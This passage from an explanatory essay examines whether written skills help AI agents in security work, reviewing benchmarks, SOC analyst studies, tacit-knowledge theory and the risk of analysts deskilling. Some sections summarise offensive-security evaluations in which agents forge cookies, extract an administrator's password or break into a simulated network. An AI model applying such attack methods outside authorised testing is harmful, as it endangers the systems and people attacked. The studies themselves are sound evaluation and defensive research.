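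- **Observe:** the hypothesis and its expected traces, such as a script that copies browser cookies or notes into a temporary folder.
- **Check:** the query that tests it.
- **Keep:** the result. The hunters searched seven days of records, including 500,000 program starts, and found one infected computer, which belonged to an executive.

An agent planning another hunt on Apple computers can find this record and reuse the query. Other projects have adopted the pattern too, including Tenable's *SOC-Hunter*, a skill for hunting across several security products. ATHF allows for agents that run queries and eventually monitor threats by themselves, but the project's documentation, PyPI's *Agentic Threat Hunting Framework*, says most teams will probably go no further than letting an AI assistant search their past hunts.

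A record of a past hunt can be wrong or unclear from the start, though it doesn't go out of date as a list of administrators does. According to Nebulock's summary, the hunt confirmed the theft, and a detection system flagged the activity before the data had left. If the alert came first, the hunt is weaker evidence that the query finds intruders nobody has noticed. ATHF's software can check that a record has the right structure and no missing fields, but it can't check the verdict. If a team closes a case as harmless and later discovers an intruder, somebody has to correct the record. Otherwise, the next agent to search the archive will find a precedent for dismissing the same signs.

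## Does written expertise make the agents better?

Google's scale for grading its hunting runbooks mostly measures whether an agent followed the procedure. To find out whether following it helps, researchers have to give the same agent the same task with and without the procedure.

### Gains across many kinds of work

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents performed with and without written skills on 84 tasks from 11 fields, including healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. In the paper's first version, from February, agents made 7,308 attempts, either without a skill, with one prepared by a person, or with one the model had written for itself before starting.

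The prepared skills raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points on average. On cybersecurity tasks they raised it from 20.8% to 44.0%. But they lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks, in one case by 39.3 points. Skills that the models wrote for themselves brought no benefit on average, with the pass rate falling by 1.3 points.

A larger version followed in June, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Prepared skills helped every combination, and the average gain was almost unchanged at 16.6 points. The gain in cybersecurity was 18.9 points (from 29.5% to 48.4%), but this figure is based on only seven tasks. Self-written skills did worse than before, cutting the pass rate by 8 to 12 points on the three combinations the researchers tried. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some spent so much effort writing them that they had too little left for the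 task, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded.

A security team that installs a skill should probably expect less than these averages. Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the February version, points out that the people who submitted the tasks also supplied the skills. One skill compares hedge funds' holdings in exactly the two quarters its task covers. Li and colleagues screened out skills that gave away answers, but a skill can fit one task unusually well without doing so. They also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which removed some of the cases most likely to lower the average.

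In ordinary use, an agent also has to choose a skill from those its team has installed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a test that compares this with giving the agent a hand-picked skill. So far it describes only the test's design, with tasks from materials science and biology.

### A hacking test with no clear gain

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports what it calls a negative result. It reanalyses 180 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 hacking challenges with the same tools but four different amounts of written guidance. The agent tried each challenge three times with each amount of guidance.

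| Guidance | Lines | Successful runs (of 45) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 55 | 35 | 20.1 min |
| Lessons from earlier attempts | 1,478 | 37 | 19.1 min |
| Attack templates | 1,976 | 38 | 18.5 min |
| Lessons, templates and guides to using them | 4,147 | 39 | 17.1 min |

The success rate rose from 77.8% to 86.7% with the fullest guidance, but chance could easily produce differences of this size. If guidance had no effect, about 71% of such experiments would still show differences at least as large among the four conditions (p = 0.71).

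However, the sample is too small to show that guidance is useless. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.9-point gain runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6. That range includes zero, but also the average gain in SkillsBench and both of its figures for cybersecurity. The gain would have passed the usual test of significance if the agent had succeeded in about 42 runs with the fullest guidance instead of 39.

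The agent also had little room to improve, as Chacko and colleagues acknowledge. It failed in only 10 runs without guidance and in 6 with the fullest guidance:

share of failures removed = (10 − 6) ÷ 10 = 40%

In the June version of SkillsBench, skills removed an average of 25.5% of failures. By this measure, the "negative" result is larger, although a difference of four runs is weak evidence.

Chacko and colleagues add that a gain this small would not justify the amount of text. The fullest guidance is 36,001 tokens long, compared with 591 for the tool descriptions (tokens are the word fragments that models process). But the agent loaded all of the guidance at the start of each run, whereas it would load a skill only when needed.

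More guidance did not help on every challenge. In one, the agent had to work out a secret from how long a program took to respond. It failed all three runs without guidance, but succeeded in two of three with the attack templates alone and in only one of three with all the guidance. The lessons from earlier attempts had steered it towards symbolic execution, a method of analysing a program's possible paths that does not suit this kind of attack.

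### Do good tools make expertise unnecessary?

Chacko and colleagues attribute their result to the quality of the feedback the agent received. Its tools responded quickly, in a fixed format and in the same way every time, so the agent could correct its own mistakes and needed less expert advice. If they are right, a skill should help more when the tools return raw text than when they return structured data. They did not test this prediction.

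Another study, *CortexCTI* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), allows a rough test. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nine types of question about threat reports and public catalogues of vulnerabilities, weaknesses and attack techniques. The agent searched this material through either a command line or seven structured tools, in each case with and without a short playbook for the type of question. Scores run from 0 to 1.

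| Interface and questions | Without playbook | With playbook | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line, 691 questions | 0.609 | 0.674 | 0.065 |
| Structured tools, 691 questions | 0.720 | 0.832 | 0.112 |
| Command line, 150 questions, playbook rewritten | 0.617 | 0.726 | 0.109 |
| Structured tools, same 150 questions | 0.728 | 0.836 | 0.108 |

Contrary to the prediction, the playbooks helped more with structured tools than with the command line on the full set of questions. The comparison may be unfair, because the playbooks seem to have been designed for the structured tools. When the researchers rewrote the steps as commands the agent could run, for a sample of 150 questions, the gain was practically the same with either interface.

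These figures don't support the idea that good tools make a playbook redundant. But neither interface showed the agent whether its final answer was right, whereas an agent in a hacking challenge knows at once whether it has obtained the hidden text. Such an immediate signal of success may replace some of an expert's advice, even if tidy output does not. To test this, researchers would have to vary the signal while keeping the tools and the task the same.

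Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the playbooks merely helped the agent format its answers, a suspicion that Evaluating Evals raises about SkillsBench. Describing the task and required format raised the command-line agent's score by only 0.013. Adding the investigation steps raised it by another 0.096.

### Tasks with a fixed routine

The type of question mattered much more than the interface. Some of the questions in CortexCTI have a fixed routine. To name the type of weakness behind a published vulnerability, the agent finds the vulnerability's entry, follows the official link and checks the entry at the other end. Other questions require it to interpret a description or to combine several reports. With the structured tools, adding a playbook closed very different shares of the gap to a perfect score:

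- following links between catalogue entries: 65%
- matching a description to an attack technique or weakness: 21%
- combining several reports: 24%

The playbook raised the score from 0.69 to 0.98 on the questions about the weakness behind a vulnerability, and from 0.55 to 0.99 on another linking task, which ends in an ATT&CK technique. But on a third linking task, where the agent was already almost perfect, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.90.

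Incident response has routines too, such as checking each place where an intruder could have left a way back in. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked 10 cloud servers, then tested agents on copies of the disks. The agents also received a security product's alerts, but only 30% to 40% of the attackers' actions had triggered one. The agents had to find traces of the rest themselves and write a cleanup plan. Without further instructions, they tended to follow the alerts and propose only the most obvious repairs.

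The researchers then gave some of the agents skills based on the practice of a working incident-response team. The skills contained general routines for investigating and repairing a server, along with templates for the reports, but no answers for the servers in the test. The researchers single out these results:

- GPT-5.4's score for planning repairs on one server rose from 26% to 83%. The attackers had guessed its password and were using it to mine cryptocurrency.
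- Claude Opus 4.7's score for detecting the means by which attackers keep their access after a restart or clean-up rose from 68% to 88%. Its score for planning their removal rose from 49% to 75%.
- GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, lost 12 points for detection on one server and 11 on another.

These are selected examples, not averages. The templates may also explain part of the gain in planning, because the scoring rewards complete plans and a template lists what a complete plan contains. Still, a rise from 26% to 83% is too large to dismiss as luck or formatting.

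The researchers suspect that GLM-5.1 went through the skill's list of categories and then stopped, so it missed traces that fit none of them. Variation between runs may also explain some of the loss. Without the skill, GLM-5.1 had the highest detection score of all 23 models on the first of those servers (82.5%) and the second highest on the other (91.2%), so its scores were more likely to fall than rise in a repeat run.

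The best-supported explanation for why skills help in some tests and not in others is the presence of a routine. A skill seems to help most when the work consists of steps that the agent can carry out but would otherwise skip. The same routine can do harm if the agent stops investigating once it has finished the list. A threat-hunting skill therefore needs an explicit instruction to look beyond its own categories.

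### Revising a skill after failures

Finding an unknown flaw in a large program is harder to reduce to a routine. In *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection*, Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues (2026) tested 37 public skills with four models on 100 real flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for a total of 14,800 runs. The agent was told which files to inspect and had to name the faulty function, the statement responsible and the type of flaw.

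It got all three right in 11.1% of runs. The best skill reached 15.75% and the worst 3%. The researchers made no runs without a skill, so these figures can show that some skills are better than others, but not that any skill is better than none. Several of the better skills combined a broad search with a separate step to verify each suspicion. Weaker ones more often began with a narrow list of things to look for.

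Results also depended on the type of flaw. Agents fully identified 39.5% of the cases in which the kernel writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. The evidence for these flaws is often in one place. Agents identified fewer than 2% of the locking errors, which depend on how separate parts of the program use the same data.

Xue and colleagues then took five of the strongest skills and had another model revise them. In each round, the agent tried the skill on the 100 known flaws, and software compared its answers with the correct ones. The model then looked for common causes of the failures and rewrote the instructions. Most of the improvement on these flaws came from the first revision.

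On 100 new flaws, the share of fully correct answers rose from 6.05% with the original skills to 11.20% with the revised ones. The study's headline figure, an eightfold improvement, comes from one of the 20 combinations of skill and model, which went from 2 correct answers in 100 to 16. Fifteen combinations improved, two stayed the same and three got worse.

In SkillsBench, skills that models wrote made agents worse, but those models wrote their instructions before attempting the task. The model that revised the kernel skills could compare failed attempts with the right answers, which may explain the different results. Access to evidence about failures may therefore matter more than whether a person or a model writes the skills. A security team could get such evidence from the saved cases it uses to retest its skills.

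An agent can also revise itself while it works on a single target. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for hacking tasks that can change four parts of its scaffold: its general strategy, its rules for using the command line, its filter for tool output, and its library of skills. After a failed attempt, a model diagnoses what went wrong and produces several new versions of the agent. The next round builds on the most promising versions, up to a total of 16 attempts.

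With four open models, this agent solved an average of 13.6 percentage points more targets than an unchanged agent that also had 16 attempts. Extra attempts alone would not have produced this gain, because the unchanged agent improved by only 1.4 points between its fourth attempt and its sixteenth. In one competition challenge, which only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams had solved, the original version used its whole budget trying to forge a login cookie. A third-generation version noticed that the server's responses to altered cookies revealed information about its database, and used them to work out the administrator's password.

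Skills are only one of the four parts that changed, so the 13.6 points do not measure what better skills contribute. Fan and colleagues also did not test whether their agent's lessons from one target help on another. Their results for ACE, an existing method in which the agent builds up one text playbook for all targets, give some reason to doubt that they would. With four attempts per target, the agent with the shared playbook did worse than the unchanged agent in 9 of 16 combinations of model and test.

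### Does a longer skill or a stronger model help?

The February version of SkillsBench suggests that skills should be short. Tasks with two or three skills gained 18.6 points, and those with four or more gained 5.9. Skills classed as comprehensive lowered the pass rate by 2.9 points. But Li and colleagues did not test a short and a long skill on the same task, and tasks that need many skills may be harder to help with. The figure for comprehensive skills also rests on only about 5% of the data in that comparison.

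Chacko and colleagues compared different amounts of guidance on the same challenges. The agent did slightly better with each larger set of guidance and finished sooner, but the content changed along with the length, and the differences may be due to chance. These results give little support to a general rule that shorter guidance is better. The trouble in the timing challenge came from a misleading lesson, which a short skill can also contain.

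A model's strength doesn't reliably predict its gain from skills either. The table groups the 18 combinations in the June version of SkillsBench by pass rate without skills.

| Combinations | Average gain | Average share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest six | 13.4 points | 25% |
| Middle six | 19.2 points | 29% |
| Weakest six | 17.2 points | 23% |

The strongest combinations gained the fewest points, but they also had the fewest failures to remove, and the last column shows little difference between the groups. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in the OpenHands scaffold.

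A model needs enough ability to carry out the instructions. The weakest combination in SkillsBench gained only 4.1 points. In the kernel study, revising the skills raised the share of fully correct answers by 9.8 points for Claude Sonnet 5 but by only 1.0 point for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model.

Xue and colleagues also sorted the failures on the new flaws by cause. They blamed the instructions for 8.7% of failures with the original skills and less than 0.1% with the revised ones. The agents still failed in 1,776 of 2,000 runs, usually because they did not examine the relevant code or drew conclusions the evidence did not support. Further editing of the skills would probably prevent few of these failures, but a stronger model might avoid many of them. None of these researchers tested GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is unclear how much written procedures would help models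 that strong.

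## Which parts of expert judgement resist being written down?

A skill can contain only what its writer got from the expert, and experts often cannot explain their own decisions. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from its own alarms. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a real threat and to explain why.

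| Case | Real threat? | Correct verdicts (of 12) | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned scan for weaknesses | No | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers | No | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection check | No | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | No | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | Yes | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right (83%), but gave a valid explanation for only 23 of those 60 (the study's summary counts 22). The gap was widest for the developers' traffic, which a firewall rule allowed. Eleven analysts recognised this as a false alarm, but only one could explain why.

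Moosmann and colleagues conclude that intuition guided the correct verdicts, and some participants confirmed that they had gone by a feeling that the activity was normal. But part of the gap may have more ordinary causes. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so someone who dismissed everything would have been right 67% of the time. The analysts also had only about five minutes per case. Many complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's list of machines. The best performers compared several log fields with that list, which would be easy to write into a skill.

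### Unstated and unstatable knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge of this kind tacit. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the claim that there are things "we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can stay upright without knowing how. In Polanyi's account, the cyclist attends to the ride as a whole, not to the many small movements it depends on. Recognition works the same way. Medical students can read about symptoms in a textbook, but they learn to recognise a disease by practising at the bedside.

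Polanyi leaves open the possibility that someone could discover the details. In one experiment he describes, people received electric shocks after seeing certain nonsense syllables. They came to expect a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones they were. The right ones were easy to see once somebody had identified them.

He also argues that instructions always leave a gap that learners have to close by their own effort. A skill with the instruction "compare the account with its usual hours" leaves the model to close the gap in the same way.

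The sociologist Harry Collins asks why a piece of knowledge remains unstated. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Relational** knowledge could be put into words, but somebody is keeping it secret or does not realise that the other person needs it.
- **Somatic** knowledge is in the body, like the cyclist's balance.
- **Collective** knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life.

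Collins argues that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee", though he accepts that a future discovery might change this. In his example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the community.

Searching logs takes little bodily skill, so the main question about a SOC's unwritten knowledge is how much of it is relational and how much is collective. A newcomer can't easily tell the two apart, because people learn both by working alongside colleagues who already have them. *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers*, a study of corporate and academic SOCs, reports that staff pass operational knowledge to one another without writing it down.

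Some expert judgement can be written down with enough effort. Sundaramurthy (2017), in *An Anthropological Study of Security Operations Centers to Improve Operational Efficiency*, describes capturing analysts' tacit knowledge by designing a system that detects phishing emails. In the six-month company study mentioned earlier, Hahn and colleagues worked on the same tasks as the analysts and asked them about the difficulties. The researchers first based their tools on playbooks and a vendor's sample queries, then added examples from their own fieldwork after early tests. The analysts later contributed real cases. Neither project measured how much knowledge remained unwritten.

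Zhang (2026) argues in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* that every stage of social science research contains some steps that can be codified, which agents can take over, and others that depend on tacit knowledge. Zhang proposes this without testing it, but threat hunting seems similar. A hunter can write down the query for night-time logons, but choosing that query and interpreting its results require judgement.

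### Noticing what is odd, and doubting the data

For *Unveiling the Hunter-Gatherers* (2024), Badva, Ramokapane and colleagues interviewed 22 threat hunters in eight countries. One said that looking at data and thinking "that looks weird" already counts as identifying a threat. Six sometimes hunted without a plan, often on a hunch.

What looks weird depends on the network. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs for *99% False Positives* (2022). One analyst described a sudden flood of ICMP traffic, which computers use to test connections and report faults. The networking team sat next to the analysts but could not explain it. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling the SOC. Another SOC had a customer that sold a "drop table", apparently a folding one. Each sale set off an alarm for SQL injection because "drop table" is also a database command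 that deletes a table.

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false positives. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most false positives were what analysts call benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate purpose. A better rule may not help in these cases, because the missing information is a fact about the business.

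Such facts are relational knowledge and are easy to write down once somebody has discovered them, but nobody can list in advance every fact that a future alert might depend on. Visiting teams try to learn the most important ones before they start. Eight of the 11 hunters Maxam and Davis interviewed mentioned this step, which takes one to three days on an unfamiliar network.

Models seem to recognise what is generally suspicious but lack this local knowledge. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* tested five models on 51 attack and harmless scenarios. The models often reported harmless activity as an attack, and their explanations suggest that unusual names and large volumes of activity triggered these false alarms. When they correctly recognised an attack, their explanations were fairly accurate.

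An expert also has to judge when the evidence is unreliable. A SOC manager told Alahmadi and colleagues about noticing that a customer's server had "gone quiet" and asking whether the customer had changed it. The customer had to check. Hunters in the study by Badva and colleagues asked about some PowerShell activity and were told that nobody at the company used PowerShell, although one senior administrator did.

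A skill can tell an agent to check for silent servers, as the one for the invented hunt does. A rule for when to doubt a colleague's answer is harder to write. A hunter who knows the company may realise that the person answering has never worked with the administrators, but would probably not think to mention this to whoever writes the skill.

### Weighing a wrong call

Part of the decision to act on an alert is arithmetic. Let p be the probability that an intruder is on a server, F the cost of isolating the server needlessly, and M the extra loss from leaving a real intruder connected. Isolating the server is the better choice when:

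p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose M is $400,000. On an ordinary day, isolating the payroll server costs $20,000, so the team should act if p is above 20,000 ÷ 420,000, or about 5%. On payday it costs $200,000, which raises the threshold to 33%. An analyst who waits for more evidence on payday is therefore being consistent.

The formula can go into a skill, but the costs are harder to specify because they depend on contracts, customers and which mistakes the organisation will tolerate. An engineer told Alahmadi and colleagues that most analysts are afraid of not reporting something to a customer, so they report too much. An analyst at another SOC said keeping systems available came first, because downtime led to fines. Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues (2017), in *Humans Are Dynamic*, concluded from four years of fieldwork that a new tool or process succeeds in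 a SOC only if it resolves conflicts inside and outside the team. Writing a fixed threshold into a rule settles such a conflict without discussion.

Experts get these decisions wrong too. In a very costly attack in 2013, hackers planted malware at the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's new detection tool raised an alarm, but the company's main SOC ignored it. The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but the security staff had turned that function off. Most SOCs avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could disrupt the business.

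In a security operations centre (SOC), the level of disruption the organisation will tolerate is hard to write down fully. Managers can set a figure, but staff also learn what the organisation really expects by watching what happens after a mistake.

### Knowing when to stop

The government teams in Maxam and Davis's study hunt at a site for one to four weeks until, in one team lead's words, "we can either find something or not". If they find nothing, they have to decide how much that should reassure them.

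Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder is on the network, and a search would find the intruder 60% of the time. Assume also that the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that an intruder is there anyway is:

(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 4.3%

After a second, independent search of the same quality, the probability of an intruder would fall to 1.7%, and each further search would reduce it by less. But if the first search could find only 20% of intruders, the probability after it would still be 8.2%.

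Deciding when to stop therefore depends heavily on how good the search was, which can't be determined from the search results. Experienced hunters estimate this from what they know about the logs and similar cases. A skill usually replaces the estimate with a fixed limit, such as the 40 queries in the invented example. That limit is easy to follow, but it's the same whether a network's logs are excellent or have large gaps.

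### Imagining what an opponent would do

A research lead described to Badva and colleagues how to plan a hunt by imagining the attack from outside. The hunter uses public information to identify how an attacker might first get in, then draws on experience to work out what a break-in on a mainframe would look like, which data the attackers would want, and what they would do with a controller for industrial machinery.

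MITRE ATT&CK can supply techniques for such a plan, but not the intruder's reasons for choosing one on this network. Hunters also revise their ideas as evidence comes in. Milani and colleagues base their account of hunting on how hunters build and refine a mental model during a session. A written hypothesis records one version of that model and may omit the alternatives the hunter rejected.

Even if this part of judgement is difficult to write down, it may not be difficult for a model to learn. The two Astra models broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, although its designers had not planted a route for them. The models must have worked out many of an intruder's possible moves themselves. The test did not measure whether they could predict what a particular criminal group would do at a particular company.

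### Three costs of writing it down

There is good evidence that written instructions go out of date. A lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that many network-based warning signs are unreliable because attackers change their addresses and their domains get shut down. The hunting teams that Maxam and Davis interviewed change their process frequently, and one interviewee described a review after basically every mission. An outdated query is dangerous because it fails silently. A search for an address that attackers have abandoned returns nothing, just as it would on a clean network.

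*Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026), a study of staff at a commercial SOC, reports that analysts can lose their knowledge of a tool's features when they stop using it, but keep the ability to approach an incident and connect the evidence. It also reports that senior analysts rely on playbooks less than beginners do. An agent skill that describes how to reason about a case may therefore stay useful longer than one full of commands for a particular product, although the study did not test this on agents.

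A second drawback is that everyone who uses the same skill may miss the same attacks. Google's sample query, for instance, ignores the authorised administrators at every organisation that uses it unchanged. If two teams each miss 20% of intrusions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss a given intrusion only 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20), but if all their misses come from one shared instruction, both will miss it 20% of the time.

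The evidence that shared skills reduce diversity in what agents find is indirect. The professionals in the Stanford test mostly found different weaknesses, so there is some diversity to lose. In APTInvestBench, all eleven models missed the start of the DarkBit program, which shows that agents can share a blind spot even without a shared skill. The tests of written skills did not measure whether agents using the same skill miss the same things. Skills might even reduce shared mistakes by making every agent check something that most would otherwise forget.

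Attackers can also read a published skill. The skill for the invented hunt searches for logons before 07:00, after 20:00 and at weekends. An intruder who had read it could avoid this search by logging on at 18:30 on a Tuesday. An intruder who knew about the limit of 40 queries could create enough suspicious but harmless activity to use them up.

This danger rests on argument rather than a documented pattern of attacks. There is also a reasonable case for publishing, since ATT&CK is public too and defenders benefit when others can find and correct mistakes in their methods. A team can publish the general procedure and keep its thresholds, local facts and schedule private. It can also vary the hours it searches, so that an intruder who knows the method still can't tell when it is safe to log on.

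### Can a model learn what nobody has written?

The best reply to Polanyi's argument is that a model can learn without stated rules, from examples and from feedback on its own attempts. Polanyi's evidence supports this reply, because the people in the shock experiment learned to expect a shock after certain syllables without being able to name them. If people can learn a pattern from its consequences alone, the lack of a written rule is no reason to think a model cannot.

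The Linux kernel study described earlier is a modest example of learning from feedback. A model revised existing skills by comparing failed attempts with the correct answers, without an expert to explain the mistakes. Agents using the revised skills usually did better on new flaws.

A hunt comes with no such list of correct answers. It may end without anyone learning whether an intruder was there.

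Some security work provides clear feedback. In the invented case, one phone call established that Hale had not made the logon. But if hunters search 1,000 networks, 50 of which contain an intruder, and find 30 of the intruders, they record the other 970 networks as clean, including the 20 where they missed one.

- clean records that are wrong = 20 ÷ 970 = 2.1%
- intrusions recorded as clean = 20 ÷ 50 = 40%

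A model trained on the records would learn to dismiss the kinds of intrusion that the hunters already miss, even though the records look almost perfect. More records of the same kind would reinforce the error.

Human hunters have a similar problem. Judging a hunter's expertise was one of the two most common difficulties that Maxam and Davis heard about. Six of their 11 subjects did not consider certificates a good measure, and team leaders relied on signs such as experience and time spent working outside office hours. Leaders would have a better measure if they regularly learned who had been right on a hunt.

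Good examples are also scarce. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* found that many public datasets had too few attacks or imprecise labels, so 25 of its 51 scenarios were staged for the study.

Staged attacks are the most promising source of feedback, because the people who run them know the right answer. A company can stage them on its own network, which also tests how well an agent knows what is normal there. The testers can remove some of the logs to see whether the agent notices the gap. They can also count how many staged intruders a search finds, and use that measured rate in the stopping calculation instead of the guess of 60% or 20%. The measured rate will be too high if real intruders are more inventive than the testers, though agents that are good at attacking could make the exercises more varied.

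Staged attacks give little help in weighing the harm of a wrong decision. They can show that an agent isolated a healthy payroll server on payday, but not how much disruption the company would accept to stop a possible theft. The agent would have to learn that from the company's past decisions, which may be few and inconsistent, or from a manager willing to state it.

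## What happens to the skill of the analysts themselves?

Agents need experienced people to write their instructions, stage the attacks that test them and take over the cases they can't settle. Many of those people learned their trade on routine alerts. ISC2 (2026), an association of security professionals, notes that AI tools increasingly perform or speed up alert triage, log analysis and basic threat hunting, and that many such tasks have traditionally gone to junior staff. If agents do most of this work, analysts may lose skills or stop questioning the agents' verdicts, and junior staff may never learn the job.

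### Why easy cases matter

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by in case it failed. The argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify in full. The operator keeps the rest, including many emergencies.
2. Handling an emergency takes knowledge that people gain only by running the process and seeing the results of their decisions. They also find it harder to recall if they seldom use it.
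3. An operator who mostly watches gets little of this practice, so someone who was once experienced can become inexperienced again.
4. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the plant. The job then demands more skill than usual from someone who now has less.

An agent that closes harmless alerts could have the same effect in a SOC. In the earlier example of a million alerts, the agent left people with about 30 a day. If it improved until half of the alerts it flagged were real, the whole team would get about four a week. Bainbridge noticed that frequent alarms keep plant operators in practice, so the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

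Analysts also learn what is normal from harmless alerts. The university analysts presumably learned about students' Cloudflare tunnels by closing many alerts about them. Someone who joins after an agent has taken over those alerts may never learn this, and would then be no better than the agent at recognising an intruder's tunnel.

### Do skills fade?

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. One analyst expected skills to erode and asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" This was a prediction, and researchers do not appear to have tested how well analysts work alone after months with an agent.

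The closest measurements come from medicine. Endoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues that compared endoscopists' unassisted examinations before and after the software was introduced. The detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall.

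The software may not be the cause. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025) suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the result as a reason for further research because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out such explanations.

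A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the AI software. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After its removal |
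|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's gain while using the software was statistically significant. The trial could have missed a modest loss of skill, because three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They had also gained well over a year of experience by then, which could hide some decline.

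Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference in timing that may explain the conflicting results. They tested doctors after taking the software away, while Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using it on other patients. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once people go back to working unaided. A SOC is more like the study by Budzyń and colleagues, because its agent stays in place and analysts work alone only occasionally.

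An analyst who relies on an agent to gather the evidence and draft the report gives up more of the work than an endoscopist using the software, who still steers the instrument and watches the screen. But spotting a polyp is mainly a visual skill, whereas an investigation depends on reasoning, which may fade more slowly. The medical results make some loss of skill plausible in a SOC but can't show how large it would be.

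### Training the skills that last

In *Toss If Perishable*, Hahn and colleagues claim that knowledge of tools perishes while investigative skill lasts. They based this on conversations with SOC staff and did not test what analysts forget. They then built a training exercise, Mock-SOC, around investigative skills and observed 25 university students using it for a total of 20 hours.

The researchers set up a network of 15 virtual machines, attacked it and saved the logs. They cut each type of record down to at most five readable fields, so trainees needed no special software. In the first scenario, attackers forged the digital tickets that a Windows network uses to check identities and then opened a file they had no right to see. The exercise had five stages:

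1. Trainees heard a 20- to 30-minute introduction to the main concepts.
2. They received a short description of the incident, a diagram of the network and a list of which employees could use which machines.
3. They had to ask for any further data and explain why they wanted it. The main clue was a mismatch between the logon records and the list of permissions.
4. They wrote a report on what had happened and how they had worked it out.
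5. The researchers explained the attack, and the group discussed what each person had done.

Seven of the 16 trainees in the first scenario understood the full attack. The second scenario, a ransomware attack on an online shop, was much harder. None of its trainees would have met the first scenario's standard for completing the task, so the researchers looked at their reasoning instead. Only three of nine asked for the folder that held a stolen copy of the company's account database.

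Trainees liked having to ask for data, and one with SOC experience said that earlier training had left no guesswork. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they learned. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up test, so it cannot show that the skills last or transfer to a real SOC. Hahn and colleagues plan to follow trainees through repeated scenarios and hope to include working analysts.

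In the first scenario, trainees asked for data aloud, and others learned by overhearing the discussion. In the second, they used a ticketing tool and much of this stopped, though the change of scenario may also have contributed. If a beginner put every question to an agent, colleagues would likewise have nothing to overhear.

Bainbridge also recommended simulators and a short period of manual work in each shift. A SOC could provide that manual work by having analysts investigate a few alerts before they see the agent's report. Bainbridge thought training should cover general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault and operators need such strategies when the procedures don't cover a problem. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence.

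### Accepting the machine's verdict

Analysts may stop using their skill even if they haven't lost it. Thurner and colleagues asked their interviewees to rate five risks of language models, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check a model's output. They may have understated this, since people tend to play down their own lapses.

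The interviewees blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine contributes to the decision. A SOC manager predicted that people would start by trusting the model on small things, then "skip the review, because it's easier", until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing.

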